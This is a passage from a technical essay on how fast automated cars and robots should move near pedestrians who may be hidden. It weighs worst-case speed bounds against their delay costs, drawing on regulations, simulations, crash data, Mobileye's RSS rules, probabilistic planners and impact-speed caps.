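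Graubohm and colleagues consider the 20 km/h reduction physically impossible in some situations, because a person can appear at an arbitrarily short distance. The regulation's own braking figures support this, since they have a vehicle start emergency braking after 0.1 seconds and take another 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s². If a person steps into the path of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and is first detected 10 m ahead, the vehicle can slow by only about 11 km/h before it reaches them. It needs nearly 14 m to slow by 20 km/h.

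The rule could also reward the wrong behaviour, because it does not specify the speed from which the reduction is measured. If it is measured from the car's speed when the person appears, a car that was doing 50 km/h and hits a child at 30 km/h passes, while a car that had already slowed to 15 km/h and hits the child at 3 km/h fails, although the slower car is far less likely to cause serious injury.

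The regulation requires anticipatory, "risk minimising behaviour" around obstructed pedestrians and cyclists when a situation could become critical, but gives no speed or distance. Such behaviour is hard to test on a track. As Graubohm and colleagues report, the international association of carmakers pointed out in 2019 that an automated car may not hold the speed set for such tests. Testers would have to match the dummy's movements to the car's actual speed. Otherwise, a car that slowed down but failed to react to the dummy could still miss it.

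The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment of March 2026, kept the 20 km/h rule for driving on streets but set a much stricter one for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. At up to 30 km/h, the car must avoid all collisions with road users who cross or stand in its path, and the tests include obstructed moving objects. The manufacturer must choose a safety distance and a maximum speed that suit the site. Car parks have many places where a person can be hidden from view, and the amendment sets no limit on how fast that person may run out. Taken literally, it therefore requires more than a planner with any realistic speed bound can guarantee.

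*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. One of them, UN Regulation No. 185, is not yet in force. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

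The new rules depend less on fixed tests. Session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe drafts that rely mainly on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough) and monitoring on the road. Gardner's *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use* (2026) summarises the central requirement as being at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Manufacturers would have to explain how they apply this standard, and the draft amendment in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* does not presume that any one approach is better than the others.

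A comparison with human drivers does not settle how fast to pass the motorhome. Graubohm and colleagues observe that even prudent drivers do not usually drive very slowly past parked vehicles in case a child runs out. A manufacturer could argue that a careful driver would pass at 30 km/h, although at that speed neither a person nor a machine could stop for a child stepping out a few metres ahead. The manufacturer could instead argue that a careful driver with faster reactions and better sensors should use them to prevent more of these collisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA Workshop on ADS Implementation Kick-off Meeting* describes a new forum where governments and industry can discuss such interpretations and propose amendments.

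## What a cautious bound costs

Slowing down for people who then stay where they are delays other road users as well as the passengers. Some of the delay comes from using a loose model, which assumes people can move in ways that their current position and velocity rule out. Better sensing can remove that part. The rest is inherent in the guarantee, because some people could reach the car's path before it stops, however accurately the car measures them.

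### A robot in a crowd

Liu and colleagues compared three safety checks by sending a simulated robot through the same crowds with each. The robot had to travel about 23 m through a hall where 25 or 60 people were walking in a loop. Depending on where the robot started, people walked in the same direction, across its path or towards it. The researchers ran every combination with ten random placements of people.

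One check built each person's reachable set from their measured velocity. Another used a fixed safety field, a zone around the robot sized for its top speed and for a person approaching at full speed. The field included a warning zone where the robot only slowed down. The third assumed that anyone could set off in any direction at full speed, and stopped the robot whenever such a person could reach it before it came to rest. The table gives the robot's average speed in metres per second.

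| Crowd | Measured velocities | Fixed safety field | Full speed in any direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 people, same direction | 1.04 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| 25 people, crossing | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
| 25 people, oncoming | 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 60 people, same direction | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.25 |
| 60 people, crossing | 0.65 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| 60 people, oncoming | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The robot reached its goal in every run, and it never hit anyone while moving. In an empty hall, it could have covered the distance in about 16 seconds. With 60 people walking in its direction, it took 108 seconds under the full-speed assumption and 26 seconds with measured velocities. The full-speed assumption therefore accounted for 82 of the 92 extra seconds.

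Measuring velocities cut the robot's time against 60 oncoming people from 520 to 159 seconds, which is still ten times as long as in an empty hall. Knowing people's velocity helps less when they are walking towards the robot, because they can reach it quickly. Some of the remaining delay may be due to the robot's planner rather than the guarantee. The planner treated people as stationary obstacles and took almost the same route every time, and one that went round groups might have lost less time.

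The fixed field is the cruder of the two conservative checks, but it was faster in five of the six crowds. Liu and colleagues attribute this to its warning zone, since the full-speed check could only stop the robot. Similarly, a car that slows down early should lose less time than one that drives normally until it has to stop.

These results come from a simulation in which the safety check took each person's position and velocity directly from the pedestrian simulator and added only small error margins. The simulated people only walked and tried to keep out of the robot's way. Real pedestrians in the Zurich recordings sometimes exceeded the model's limits, so a robot on a street would need wider sets and would lose some of this advantage.

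Factories have a similar problem. In *Improving Efficiency of Human-Robot Coexistence while Guaranteeing Safety*, Pereira, Baumann and colleagues (2023) observe that engineers often replace a robot's cage with a static safety zone, which can leave the robot idle too much of the time.

### Delay along a busy kilometre

On a road, the car loses time while it brakes and again while it speeds up. Slowing from speed v₁ to v₂ at a steady deceleration a takes longer than driving on at v₁, by this amount:

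time lost = (v₁ − v₂)²/(2·a·v₁)

The same formula gives the time lost while speeding up again. Suppose a person whose speed bound is 2.0 m/s stands three metres from the path of the automated car from the earlier examples. The car slows from 50 to 25 km/h at a comfortable 3.4 m/s², holds that speed for less than two metres, and then accelerates at an assumed 2 m/s². It loses 1.5 seconds in total, with 0.5 seconds lost while braking, 0.1 seconds at the lower speed and 0.9 seconds while accelerating.

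The table applies this to people standing at equal distances along one kilometre, with no traffic lights or other cars.

| People along the kilometre | Travel time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72 s | 50 km/h |
| 5 | 79 s | 45 km/h |
| 10 | 87 s | 41 km/h |
| 50 | 122 s | 30 km/h |
| Too many to speed up in between | 144 s | 25 km/h |

The delay per person falls once people stand less than about 60 m apart, because the car no longer gets back to 50 km/h between them. Ten people waiting at one bus stop delay the car little more than one person does. On a real street, the delay would also be smaller than the table suggests, because a car that drove faster would spend some of the time it saved waiting at the next red light.

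Much of this delay comes from the loose model. If the car can measure that the person is standing still, and the planner assumes the person can accelerate at no more than 2.0 m/s², the car can pass at 37 km/h and loses only 0.4 seconds. It loses no time if the person is walking away from the road at 1.4 m/s.

The model matters even more when the pavement is close. At a gap of one metre, the plain speed bound keeps the car at a standstill. With the acceleration limit, the car can pass if its measurements are perfect, and it loses about four seconds per person, a noticeable delay that still leaves the street usable.

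Better tracking cannot help with people the car cannot see, and Liu and colleagues accept that the car must still assume these people could be moving at full speed. Along a row of parked vehicles, there is a hidden space every few metres, so the car may have no chance to speed up between them.

### Traffic behind the car

In the Mobileye paper *Vision Zero*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2018) object to slowing cars down everywhere. As an example of how such measures reduce a road's throughput, they write that cutting the speed limit from 50 to 30 km/h increases travel time by 66%.

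Travel time differs from throughput, which is the number of cars that pass a point in an hour and depends mostly on the gaps between them. Suppose cars are 5 m long and leave a gap of 2 m plus the distance they travel in 1.5 seconds. A lane then carries about 1,800 cars an hour at 50 km/h and 1,540 at 30 km/h. Slowing from 50 to 30 km/h therefore raises travel time by two thirds but reduces throughput by only 14%. The Mobileye paper doesn't measure either effect.

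Repeated slowing can delay traffic more than a steady lower speed because each car disturbs those behind it. *Complete Street Design informed by Multi-Agent Simulation* (2026) simulated five pedestrian crossings at the same spot between junctions, which forced approaching vehicles to yield. Queues formed, then gradually dissolved once the road was clear. On a quiet street, the delay therefore stays local, but if the next person steps out before the queue has gone, the queue can keep growing.

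Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want cars to slow down only where the situation calls for it. A car with a map of where hidden pedestrians are likely could adjust its speed slightly in advance. Worst-case planning with a speed bound also slows the car only in particular places, so comparing it with a blanket 30 km/h limit is unfair except on streets where people stand all along the kerb.

*A Right-of-Way Based Strategy to Implement Safe and Efficient Driving* (2019) similarly criticises Mobileye's own rules, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, as conservative and not efficient enough at junctions without signals, because each car decides alone. It proposes that cars communicate and assign the right of way. This could reduce delays between cars, but it doesn't extend to a pedestrian at the kerb, who has no transmitter.

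Drivers may also take advantage of cautious cars. *The Impact of Cut-ins on Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Flow* (2026) models human drivers who cut in front of cooperative automated cars when the gap is 12 m, but want 23 m in front of other human drivers. In the model, the road's capacity fell from about 1,400 to 1,300 vehicles an hour when half the cars were automated, and exceeded its original level only when more than 85% were.

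Other research predicts gains in capacity, and *Understanding traffic flow evolution in mixed autonomy traffic* (2026) explains why results differ. Studies that assume connected cars driving close together often find improvements, whereas measurements of commercial systems have found cautious gaps and delayed responses. All of this research concerns the spacing between cars. It makes it plausible that cars that are cautious about pedestrians would also reduce capacity, but it doesn't show by how much.

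### Hard braking and rear-end collisions

Caution can also injure people. In May 2024, the US road safety regulator NHTSA began investigating Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, after two motorcyclists ran into the backs of its vehicles and were hurt. NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) concludes that the company's vehicles contributed to four collisions by braking hard, three of which caused injuries. All four involved a vulnerable road user.

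Zoox wrote in its recall notice that its software may have "reacted over-cautiously and braked unnecessarily hard". According to Claims Journal's *Amazon’s Robotaxi Unit Zoox Agrees to Recall Over Braking Issue* (2025), one trigger was a cyclist in or near an adjacent crosswalk when the vehicle's light had just turned green.

NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024) covers the larger robotaxi fleet of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The regulator counted 7,632 hard-braking events, including those where hard braking was appropriate. It found that Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a vulnerable road user. Both companies changed their software, and the regulator closed both cases after seeing data on the results. This kind of needless braking comes from faults in perception or prediction, so engineers can reduce it without giving up the guarantee.

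*Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) sorted 322 automated-car crashes into 24 types. The three most common were all rear-end types and together made up 55% of the crashes. This high share does not show that automated cars are hit from behind unusually often. If a car rarely causes other kinds of crash, being hit from behind will make up most of its crashes even if it happens no more often than to other cars.

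*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compares how often other drivers rear-end Waymo's driverless cars with how often they rear-end human drivers in the same areas. It uses Waymo crash reports from 2021 to 2024, limited to crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars were rear-ended in 13 two-vehicle crashes, compared with about 22 expected at the rate for human drivers. This is 40% fewer, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 65% fewer to 3% more, so the difference could be due to chance.

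This is a useful test because a crash counted as rear-end if a car braked for a pedestrian and the driver behind hit it, so the 13 would include any such crashes caused by yielding. The result is evidence against the idea that a cautious automated car must be hit from behind more often. It is weaker evidence about worst-case planning, because Waymo's cars may well take more risk near pedestrians than a strict speed bound would allow.

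How the car slows down matters a lot to the driver behind. If the automated car makes its hardest stop from 50 km/h, a driver following at the same speed, with Smith's one-second reaction and braking of 4.9 m/s², needs a gap of about 20 m to avoid hitting it. If the car instead slows to 25 km/h at 3.4 m/s², 5 m is enough. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues make the same argument for driver assistance systems, where they want to replace late emergency braking with earlier braking that builds up gradually. This would also make a false alarm less dangerous.

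An emergency stop remains part of the guarantee, but it is less dangerous to the people behind if the car has already slowed for a person at the kerb before that person steps out. When both vehicles are travelling at 25 km/h, the driver behind needs a gap of about 8 m to cope with the hardest stop, instead of 20 m.

### People who learn that the car will stop

If a car always yields to pedestrians, they may no longer wait for it. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) compares crossing the road to the game of chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually yield today, even when they have priority, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. Millard-Ball expects this to change when they know that the car will obey the law and brake. They could then cross whenever they like, provided the car has enough distance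 to stop.

Worst-case planning makes sure the car slows enough to avoid a collision, so people can more often step out in front of it with little risk. Better sensing does not remove this drawback, and may worsen it by making the car more dependable.

Stopping delays the car more than slowing down does. Braking from 50 km/h to a standstill and speeding up again, at the rates used above, loses 5.5 seconds, and the car also has to wait for the person to cross. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) suggests reducing this delay by yielding early and slowly, so that the car may be able to accelerate again without stopping completely. People also find early braking comfortable and easy to understand.

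In the extreme case, known as the freezing robot problem, people step in front of a vehicle so often that it makes little or no progress. Soni and Fox (2026) tested a possible solution in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. Their vehicle repeatedly chose between driving fast and driving at half speed. It became more likely to yield as it got closer to the pedestrian, but there was always some chance that it wouldn't, which gave the pedestrian a reason to give way. The threat of slightly intruding on the pedestrian's personal space may be enough for this to work, but a passively safe vehicle could not keep moving if contact were possible.

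Twenty-seven people each made 20 crossings in front of the vehicle, which moved at only 0.2 m/s, so the researchers had them take small steps to match its speed. When pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet, the pedestrian went first 57% of the time. The game model fitted best when a collision or near-contact was treated as being as bad for people as losing three seconds, a penalty far too low for ordinary traffic. Soni and Fox suggest that participants may have relied on the safety operator on board to stop the vehicle.

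The operator had to make three emergency stops. The participants involved said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive if there had been no operator. Three incidents in such an artificial setting are weak evidence of how often people would do this on a street, but they are consistent with Millard-Ball's argument that people will take advantage of a car that reliably stops.

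Other evidence is mixed. *Wait or cross?* (2026) lists an Australian survey of 493 people, who reported a stronger intention to make risky crossings in front of automated cars than in front of human drivers. It also lists a virtual-reality experiment with 60 people in Versailles, who hesitated and took longer to cross in front of automated cars. But when an automated car gave way in the near lane and a conventional one was approaching in the far lane, people tended to accept shorter gaps. An automated car that yields could therefore lead someone to step in front of a car in the far lane that isn't yielding.

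People also have to recognise that a car drives itself before they can take advantage of its caution. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball's argument depends on this, and that people may keep waiting for cars to pass while human drivers and automated cars share the road. Today's robotaxis are easy to recognise by their sensors and markings, so the need to recognise them gives them little protection.

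Automated cars don't always yield, however. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that a Washington Post journalist in San Francisco counted more than a dozen Waymos in a week that failed to stop for him at a marked crosswalk. Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks* quotes a video in which he says that they stopped about three times in ten, but that he could make one stop by darting into the street. A pedestrian therefore has little power over such a car unless they are prepared to run in front of it.

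Not all of this delay is a loss to society, because a pedestrian who makes a car wait saves time. According to Millard-Ball, cities might respond by putting up fences, removing crosswalks and punishing jaywalkers, or by creating more pedestrian streets and moving drop-off points to the edge of busy districts.

### Travellers who go back to driving

An automated car prevents no injuries if people find it too slow and drive themselves instead. According to UC Santa Cruz, where Millard-Ball worked, his model suggests that delays in city traffic may hamper the adoption of automated cars. Boing Boing's *Game theory* (2017) quotes an article predicting that being able to read email on the way to work won't be worth the extra travel time. Both claims are predictions, not observations of what travellers did.

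On a street with ten people per kilometre, the plain speed bound adds 75 seconds to a 5 km trip. That seems too little to make many passengers want to drive themselves. They are more likely to give up on a car that crawls past parked cars for the whole trip, or that stops whenever a teenager tries to make it stop for fun.

These drawbacks have to be weighed against the injuries that lower speeds prevent. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concede that when a car hits a pedestrian, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h can mean a mild injury instead of a death. At 25 km/h, a car has a quarter of the kinetic energy it has at 50. It can also stop before hitting many people it would otherwise have hit.

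Whether a delay of 1.5 seconds per person is worthwhile depends on how often people step out in front of a car that could not have stopped in time without slowing beforehand. If one person in 100,000 does so, cars lose about 42 hours in total for each collision they prevent. If one in a million does, they lose about 417 hours.

Crash records don't settle the question. Waymo reports 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than its benchmark for human drivers. Teoh and colleagues found one Waymo crash with a pedestrian that met their threshold, compared with about four expected, but these numbers are too small to establish a difference. Neither comparison separates the effect of slowing near pedestrians from the effects of reacting faster or never driving drunk.

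Crash rates can give a rough idea of how much it would matter if passengers switched back to driving themselves. Teoh and colleagues found 0.28 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo and 1.49 for human drivers. If extra caution halved Waymo's rate to 0.14, the benefit would disappear once passengers drove themselves for about 10% of those miles. Even if extra caution prevented every Waymo injury crash, the benefit would disappear at about 19%.

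These percentages are probably somewhat low for cars with passengers. Nearly half of the Waymos in the crashes that Teoh and colleagues counted were empty, so fewer people could be hurt. With passengers, the automated cars' injury rate would be higher, so extra caution could prevent more injuries, and more people would have to switch back to cancel the benefit.

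## When to accept less than the worst case

If engineers find that the full guarantee makes the car too slow, they can weaken it in three ways. They can require the car to avoid only collisions for which it would be to blame, accept a small probability of hitting someone, or accept impacts below a certain speed. Each option lets the car pass the person at the kerb faster but exposes that person to a risk of collisions that the full guarantee ruled out.

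### Avoiding blame

Mobileye based Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* argues that nobody could drive while allowing for the worst case, so drivers make reasonable assumptions about other people. RSS turns such assumptions into formulas. Mobileye's *RSS Explained* (2019) states them as five rules: keep your distance from the car in front, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be cautious where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

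The RSS paper assumes that someone standing on a residential road might set off in any direction, accelerate at 2 m/s² for half a second, and then slow to a stop at the same rate. They would travel 50 cm, so the car must be able to stay outside a circle of that radius. A car whose path runs a metre away never enters the circle, so this condition doesn't limit its speed. This result depends heavily on the assumption that the person stops. With a speed bound of 2.0 m/s and no such assumption, the arrival-time rule would keep the same car at a standstill.

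Hidden pedestrians get a separate rule. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* describes a child who chases a ball out from behind a parked car at 10 km/h. The automated car's camera first detects the child when the car is less than 30 cm short of the child's path. Mobileye puts the child's safe distance at about 15 m, more than the width of the street, and concludes that the car must be able to stop within those 30 cm. The car would then have to drive at less than 1 m/s, even 5 m away from the parked cars, which Mobileye calls "too defensive".

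The example ignores the 1.8 seconds the child takes to cross those 5 m at 10 km/h, so it makes worst-case planning look stricter than it needs to be. Under the arrival-time rule, the automated car from the earlier examples could drive at 32 km/h and still stop before the child reached its path.

Mobileye instead sets two conditions under which the car is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian. Both apply from the exposure time, the first moment the car could have seen the person. First, the car must not accelerate during its response time and must then brake until it stops or the collision happens. Second, its average speed between exposure and collision must be lower than the pedestrian's.

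The RSS paper derives a constant speed at which a car that brakes properly is certain to escape blame. In the notation used for the kerb, the formula reduces to:

v·t + v²/2a < d

The car's stopping distance must be shorter than the lateral gap. The limit is tightest when a pedestrian appears as far ahead of the car as they are to the side of its path. For the same automated car, the formula gives a maximum speed of 20 km/h at a gap of 5 m, 14 km/h at 3 m and 6 km/h at 1 m.

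The pedestrian's speed determines who is protected, although it does not appear in the formula. At a 3 m gap and 14 km/h, the car can stop for anyone moving at up to 10 km/h. If the jaywalker who ran at 4.6 m/s (about 17 km/h) came out instead, the car would still be moving at about 10 km/h when they reached its path. The car would not be to blame, because the jaywalker was moving faster than the car. Comparing speeds is an odd way to assign blame, because it lets a car hit a sprinting child at a higher speed than a strolling adult, although the child is no better able to withstand the impact.

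Graubohm and colleagues find Mobileye's position contradictory because Mobileye rejects slowing down for a person who might emerge from any hidden space as over-defensive, yet its average-speed condition may require less than 10 km/h near such spaces before anyone has appeared. The formula does give less than 10 km/h wherever the gap is narrower than about 2 m. But the contradiction is weaker than it looks, because Mobileye was objecting to a limit of 3.6 km/h at a gap of 5 m, where its own condition allows 20 km/h.

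Their other objection, which is harder to answer, is that RSS is designed to exclude responsibility rather than to show that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Mobileye does not explain which assumptions led to its two conditions, or assess the residual risk, which is the risk that remains when the car keeps to every assumption it was designed on.

A later version of the RSS paper instead sets limits on how fast hidden road users can reasonably be moving, and it lets the car assume that a hidden pedestrian will not cut in front of it. A child running out from behind a van then counts as an unreasonable situation, so the car did not have to slow down for it.

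### Whether RSS proves safety

In 2024 David Manheim used RSS as an example of provable safety in *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*, a post on the online forum LessWrong. He proposed running RSS on software that engineers had proved correct, and using conventional reliability figures for the sensors. He originally wrote that cars following these rules would have accidents only if their sensors were wrong.

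In the comments under the post, a critic called Oliver objected that a car with perfect sensors can still misjudge a slippery road or misread a street's layout. He also said that RSS didn't mention pedestrians, but Manheim and another commenter showed that it did. Oliver then argued instead that the paper assumes pedestrians follow RSS too, so its proofs hold in a simplified world, and the whole difficulty is applying them to a real street.

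Manheim conceded that he should have written that the cars would only "cause" accidents, not only "have" them. He corrected the post but stood by the narrower claim. He argued that no driver can both get anywhere and never hit someone who jumps out from behind an obstacle, so safety has to come from each participant following rules that minimise foreseeable dangers. Oliver doubted that either of them really cared about responsibility, and thought a car could obey RSS and still drive recklessly among pedestrians if its assumptions about them were wrong.

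Manheim quoted the 50 cm circle to show that RSS does require caution. The passage supports Oliver's position more, because a car can satisfy that condition while passing a metre from a child at full speed. The paper's proof that no collisions occur also assumes that every road user complies. Without that assumption, it proves only that the car will not be responsible for a collision. That may matter a great deal in court, but it doesn't limit how many people the car hits.

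In the same discussion, the computer scientist Tom Dietterich objected more broadly that nobody can prove safety in an open world, because the car would need a perfect measure of its own uncertainty, including about things its designers never considered. For instance, companies keep selling new kinds of personal transport, whose riders move in highly variable ways. He suggested the phrase "provable safety modulo assumptions" and proposed measuring progress by how far engineers can reduce those assumptions. Manheim renamed the post accordingly.

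The phrase fits worst-case planning with a speed bound just as well. But a speed bound only requires engineers to assume how fast people move, which they can test against recordings, whereas RSS also requires assumptions about how people ought to behave.

### Accepting a small probability of collision

A probabilistic planner slows down according to how likely someone is to step out. It can use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing actions without observing everything that matters. The planner assigns a probability to each possible situation, updates these probabilities with every measurement, and picks the action with the highest expected total reward.

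*Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk* (Thornton, 2018) applied this to a simulated crosswalk behind a large parked vehicle. At each step, the planner chose a speed from 0 to 100% of the desired speed. It earned 100 points for reaching the end of the route, lost 50 if it failed to yield to someone crossing, and lost 5 if it drove faster than 6 m/s (22 km/h) without a pedestrian in view. Thornton assumed that anyone in the crosswalk was standing still.

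With a pedestrian hidden behind the parked vehicle, the car using the probabilistic planner slowed to about 2 m/s and crept forward until it was too close to steer round the obstruction. Thornton also tested a simple rule that slowed the car according to how much of its surroundings was hidden from its sensors. With this rule, the car got past the parked vehicle but sped up again too early and narrowly missed the pedestrian. Thornton judged the probabilistic planner too conservative and concluded that its model of what the sensors would detect needed improvement.

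The initial probabilities may also have contributed. Thornton started with a uniform distribution, which assigns a 50% chance to a pedestrian being in the crosswalk. At that probability, the expected penalty for driving on is 25 points per step. If the chance were one in 100,000, as it might be for a gap between parked cars, the expected penalty would be 0.0005 points and the car would hardly slow down. Engineers could raise the penalty to compensate, but they would then have to decide how much delay to accept to prevent one collision.

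A more recent method lets engineers set the acceptable risk directly. Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*, start with a tolerance ε, such as 5%, and require the car to stay clear of everyone with a probability of at least 1 − ε. They first simulate many runs from each combination of position and speed. In each run the car drives normally until it sees someone and then brakes. The share of runs without a collision gives the safety probability Ψ for that position and speed. While driving, the controller looks up Ψ and restricts the car's acceleration so that:

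dΨ/dt ≥ −0.2(Ψ − (1 − ε))

Ψ may fall while it is above the required level, but it must fall more slowly as it nears that level, and it must rise if it drops below. Wang and colleagues prove that if a car starts with a high enough safety probability and meets this condition at every step, the overall probability stays within the tolerance.

The method was tested in a driving simulator, with a parked truck hiding the pedestrians. One comparison controller braked briefly whenever there was any risk. Another used reachable sets and assumed that hidden people move no faster than 1 m/s. The table gives the share of 50 runs that had no collision, and the travel time.

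| Start | Tolerance | Probabilistic | Braking at any risk | Reachable sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 m away, 2 m/s | 10% | 98%, 26.9 s | 100%, 55.5 s | 94%, 38.3 s |
| 120 m away, 6 m/s | 5% | 98%, 23.5 s | 98%, 31.4 s | 90%, 29.2 s |
| 60 m away, 2 m/s | 10% | 100%, 11.2 s | 98%, 22.6 s | 82%, 27.5 s |

The probabilistic controller was the fastest of the three every time, and about as safe as the one that braked at any risk. The reachable-set controller should not have hit anyone, but it did, and Wang and colleagues attribute the collisions to an inaccurate model of the car's dynamics. Its results are therefore weak evidence of how much a working worst-case guarantee would slow the car.

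Fifty runs are also too few to confirm the 5% limit, because one collision in 50 is compatible with a true rate of up to 9%. The proof does support the limit within the model. Even a cruise controller that ignored hidden people completed all 50 runs from 180 m away without a collision, but it hit someone in 13 of the 50 runs from 120 m away.

The model's pedestrians all walk at exactly 1 m/s, slower than any of the published speed bounds, so the car never meets anyone running. The first pedestrian sets off after a random delay of at most 10 seconds, centred on 1.5 seconds, so someone walks out in every run of the model. The car therefore faces far more pedestrians than it would on a real street.

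### Rare behaviour

A tolerance of 5% would allow a collision at one in 20 such junctions. On real streets the tolerance would have to be thousands of times smaller, and the answer would depend on people who rarely appear in the data, such as a child who sprints out or a rider on an e-scooter. A distribution that fits ordinary pedestrians well can be very inaccurate for them.

The RSS paper shows why testing can't easily fill this gap. It gives human drivers a rate of one fatal accident per million hours on average. A system with the same rate would still have a 37% chance of driving a million hours without one, so a clean record of that length, about 30 million miles at 30 mph, is weak evidence that the system is as safe as a human driver. Testing for a rate a thousand times lower would take about 30 billion miles, which would have to be driven again after any change to the planning software.

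Using simulation shifts the problem to predicting how people will react to the car. The RSS paper points out that a simulator that predicts accidents correctly for one driving style may be wrong for another, because people may react to the new style in ways the simulator doesn't include. For example, pedestrians who learn that a car always stops may step in front of it more often.

Graubohm and colleagues note that to quantify the residual risk from hidden people, engineers would need to know how often pedestrians step into the lane from hidden spaces in the area where the car operates. A large fleet could measure this by recording how often someone steps out as its cars pass such spaces. But a citywide average may be far too low for a street beside a playground when school ends, and it may take years to record enough cases on that street to estimate its rate separately.

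Worst-case planning has the same problem with unusually fast people, but a probabilistic planner also needs data on how often, when, and from where people step out.

### Limiting the speed of impact

Passive safety treats all impacts alike, but engineers can instead allow collisions up to a chosen impact speed, v_impact. If the person sets off when the car is travelling at v, the car responds after t seconds and then brakes until the person arrives at time T. By then it has lost a(T − t) of its speed, so it is moving at v − a(T − t). Keeping this at or below v_impact gives:

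v ≤ v_impact + a(T − t)

The rule adds the permitted impact speed, v_impact, to the safe speed from the arrival-time rule. For a person three metres from the car's path with a speed bound of 2.0 m/s, the arrival time T is 1.5 seconds, and a v_impact of 10 km/h raises the limit on the car's speed from 25 to 35 km/h. A person who arrives later meets a slower car, so nobody who stays under the speed bound is hit at more than v_impact. If the person could arrive before the brakes take effect, the car's speed must not exceed v_impact.

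The cap makes the most difference where people stand close to the car's path. At a gap of one metre, a cap of 10 km/h lets the car drive past at 10 km/h instead of stopping. The cap hardly changes the distance needed to stop short of someone further ahead, because a braking car slows from 10 km/h to a stop in just over half a metre.

The table shows the effects of different caps at the 3 m gap. The time lost is for a car that would otherwise drive at 50 km/h, with the same comfortable braking and acceleration as before. The last column gives the impact speed if a child exceeds the bound by running out at 10 km/h.

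| Permitted impact speed | Car's speed limit | Time lost per person | Impact with the running child |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km/h | 25 km/h | 1.5 s | 10 km/h |
| 5 km/h | 30 km/h | 1.0 s | 15 km/h |
| 10 km/h | 35 km/h | 0.6 s | 20 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 45 km/h | 0.1 s | 30 km/h |

Permitting impacts at up to 10 km/h avoids most of the delay. It also uses up the margin that protects people who move faster than expected, so the running child is hit at 20 km/h instead of 10 km/h, with four times the energy. Engineers should therefore choose the speed bound and the impact cap together, because the errors from a low bound and a high cap add up. With a bound of 2.78 m/s, which covers the child, a 10 km/h cap would let the car drive at 24 km/h, almost as fast as a bound of 2.0 m/s would allow with no permitted impact.

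A cap would also fix the flaw in the EU's 20 km/h rule for hidden pedestrians, because a car that had already slowed could easily meet the cap by braking.

### How much harm a low-speed impact does

To choose a cap, engineers need to know how the risk of injury rises with impact speed. *Predicting Autonomous Vehicle Collision Injury Severity Levels for Ethical Decision Making* (2022) lists the pedestrian's age and the type of vehicle as the other main influences. It cites a fatality curve that Rosén and Sander based on impact speed, and one for a 40-year-old that Kröyer based on mean travelling speed. A curve based on travelling speed is unsuitable for setting a cap because drivers often brake before they hit someone, so the curve would make a given impact speed look safer than it is.

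Fatality curves also leave out broken bones and head injuries that people survive. *Safety benefit assessment of autonomous emergency braking and steering systems* (2019) also covers serious injuries, using a probit model based on police-recorded injuries. The model uses the normal distribution to convert a score into a probability, and for pedestrians this score rises by 0.033 per unit of the car's speed. If the unit is km/h, as is usual in European crash research, an extra 10 km/h raises a 1% risk of serious injury to 2.3%, and a 10% risk to 17%. Raising the cap from 10 to 20 km/h could therefore more than double a small risk.

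Even an impact at jogging speed can break a leg. *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children* describes tests in which a service robot or similar device struck crash-test dummies. The estimated probability of a shin fracture in an adult was 7.7% at 1.0 m/s, 14.9% at 1.5 m/s and 33.2% at 3.1 m/s (11 km/h). These percentages don't apply to cars, because a car's bumper has a different shape, height and stiffness, but they make it unwise to assume that an impact at 10 km/h is harmless without testing the actual vehicle.

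In the same research, the risk of a fracture was 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70. If those ratios hold at 3.1 m/s, more than half of the people over 70 struck by the device would break a shin. A cap based on an average adult would therefore fail to protect many of the people who find it hardest to get out of the way.

*Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads* found that children in the United States had lower pedestrian injury rates than adults aged 20 to 39 between 2016 and 2020. These rates depend on how much time people spend near traffic, so they don't show that children withstand impacts better. The paper also describes running out into the road as a particular hazard for the youngest pedestrians, who are also among those most likely to exceed a low speed bound.

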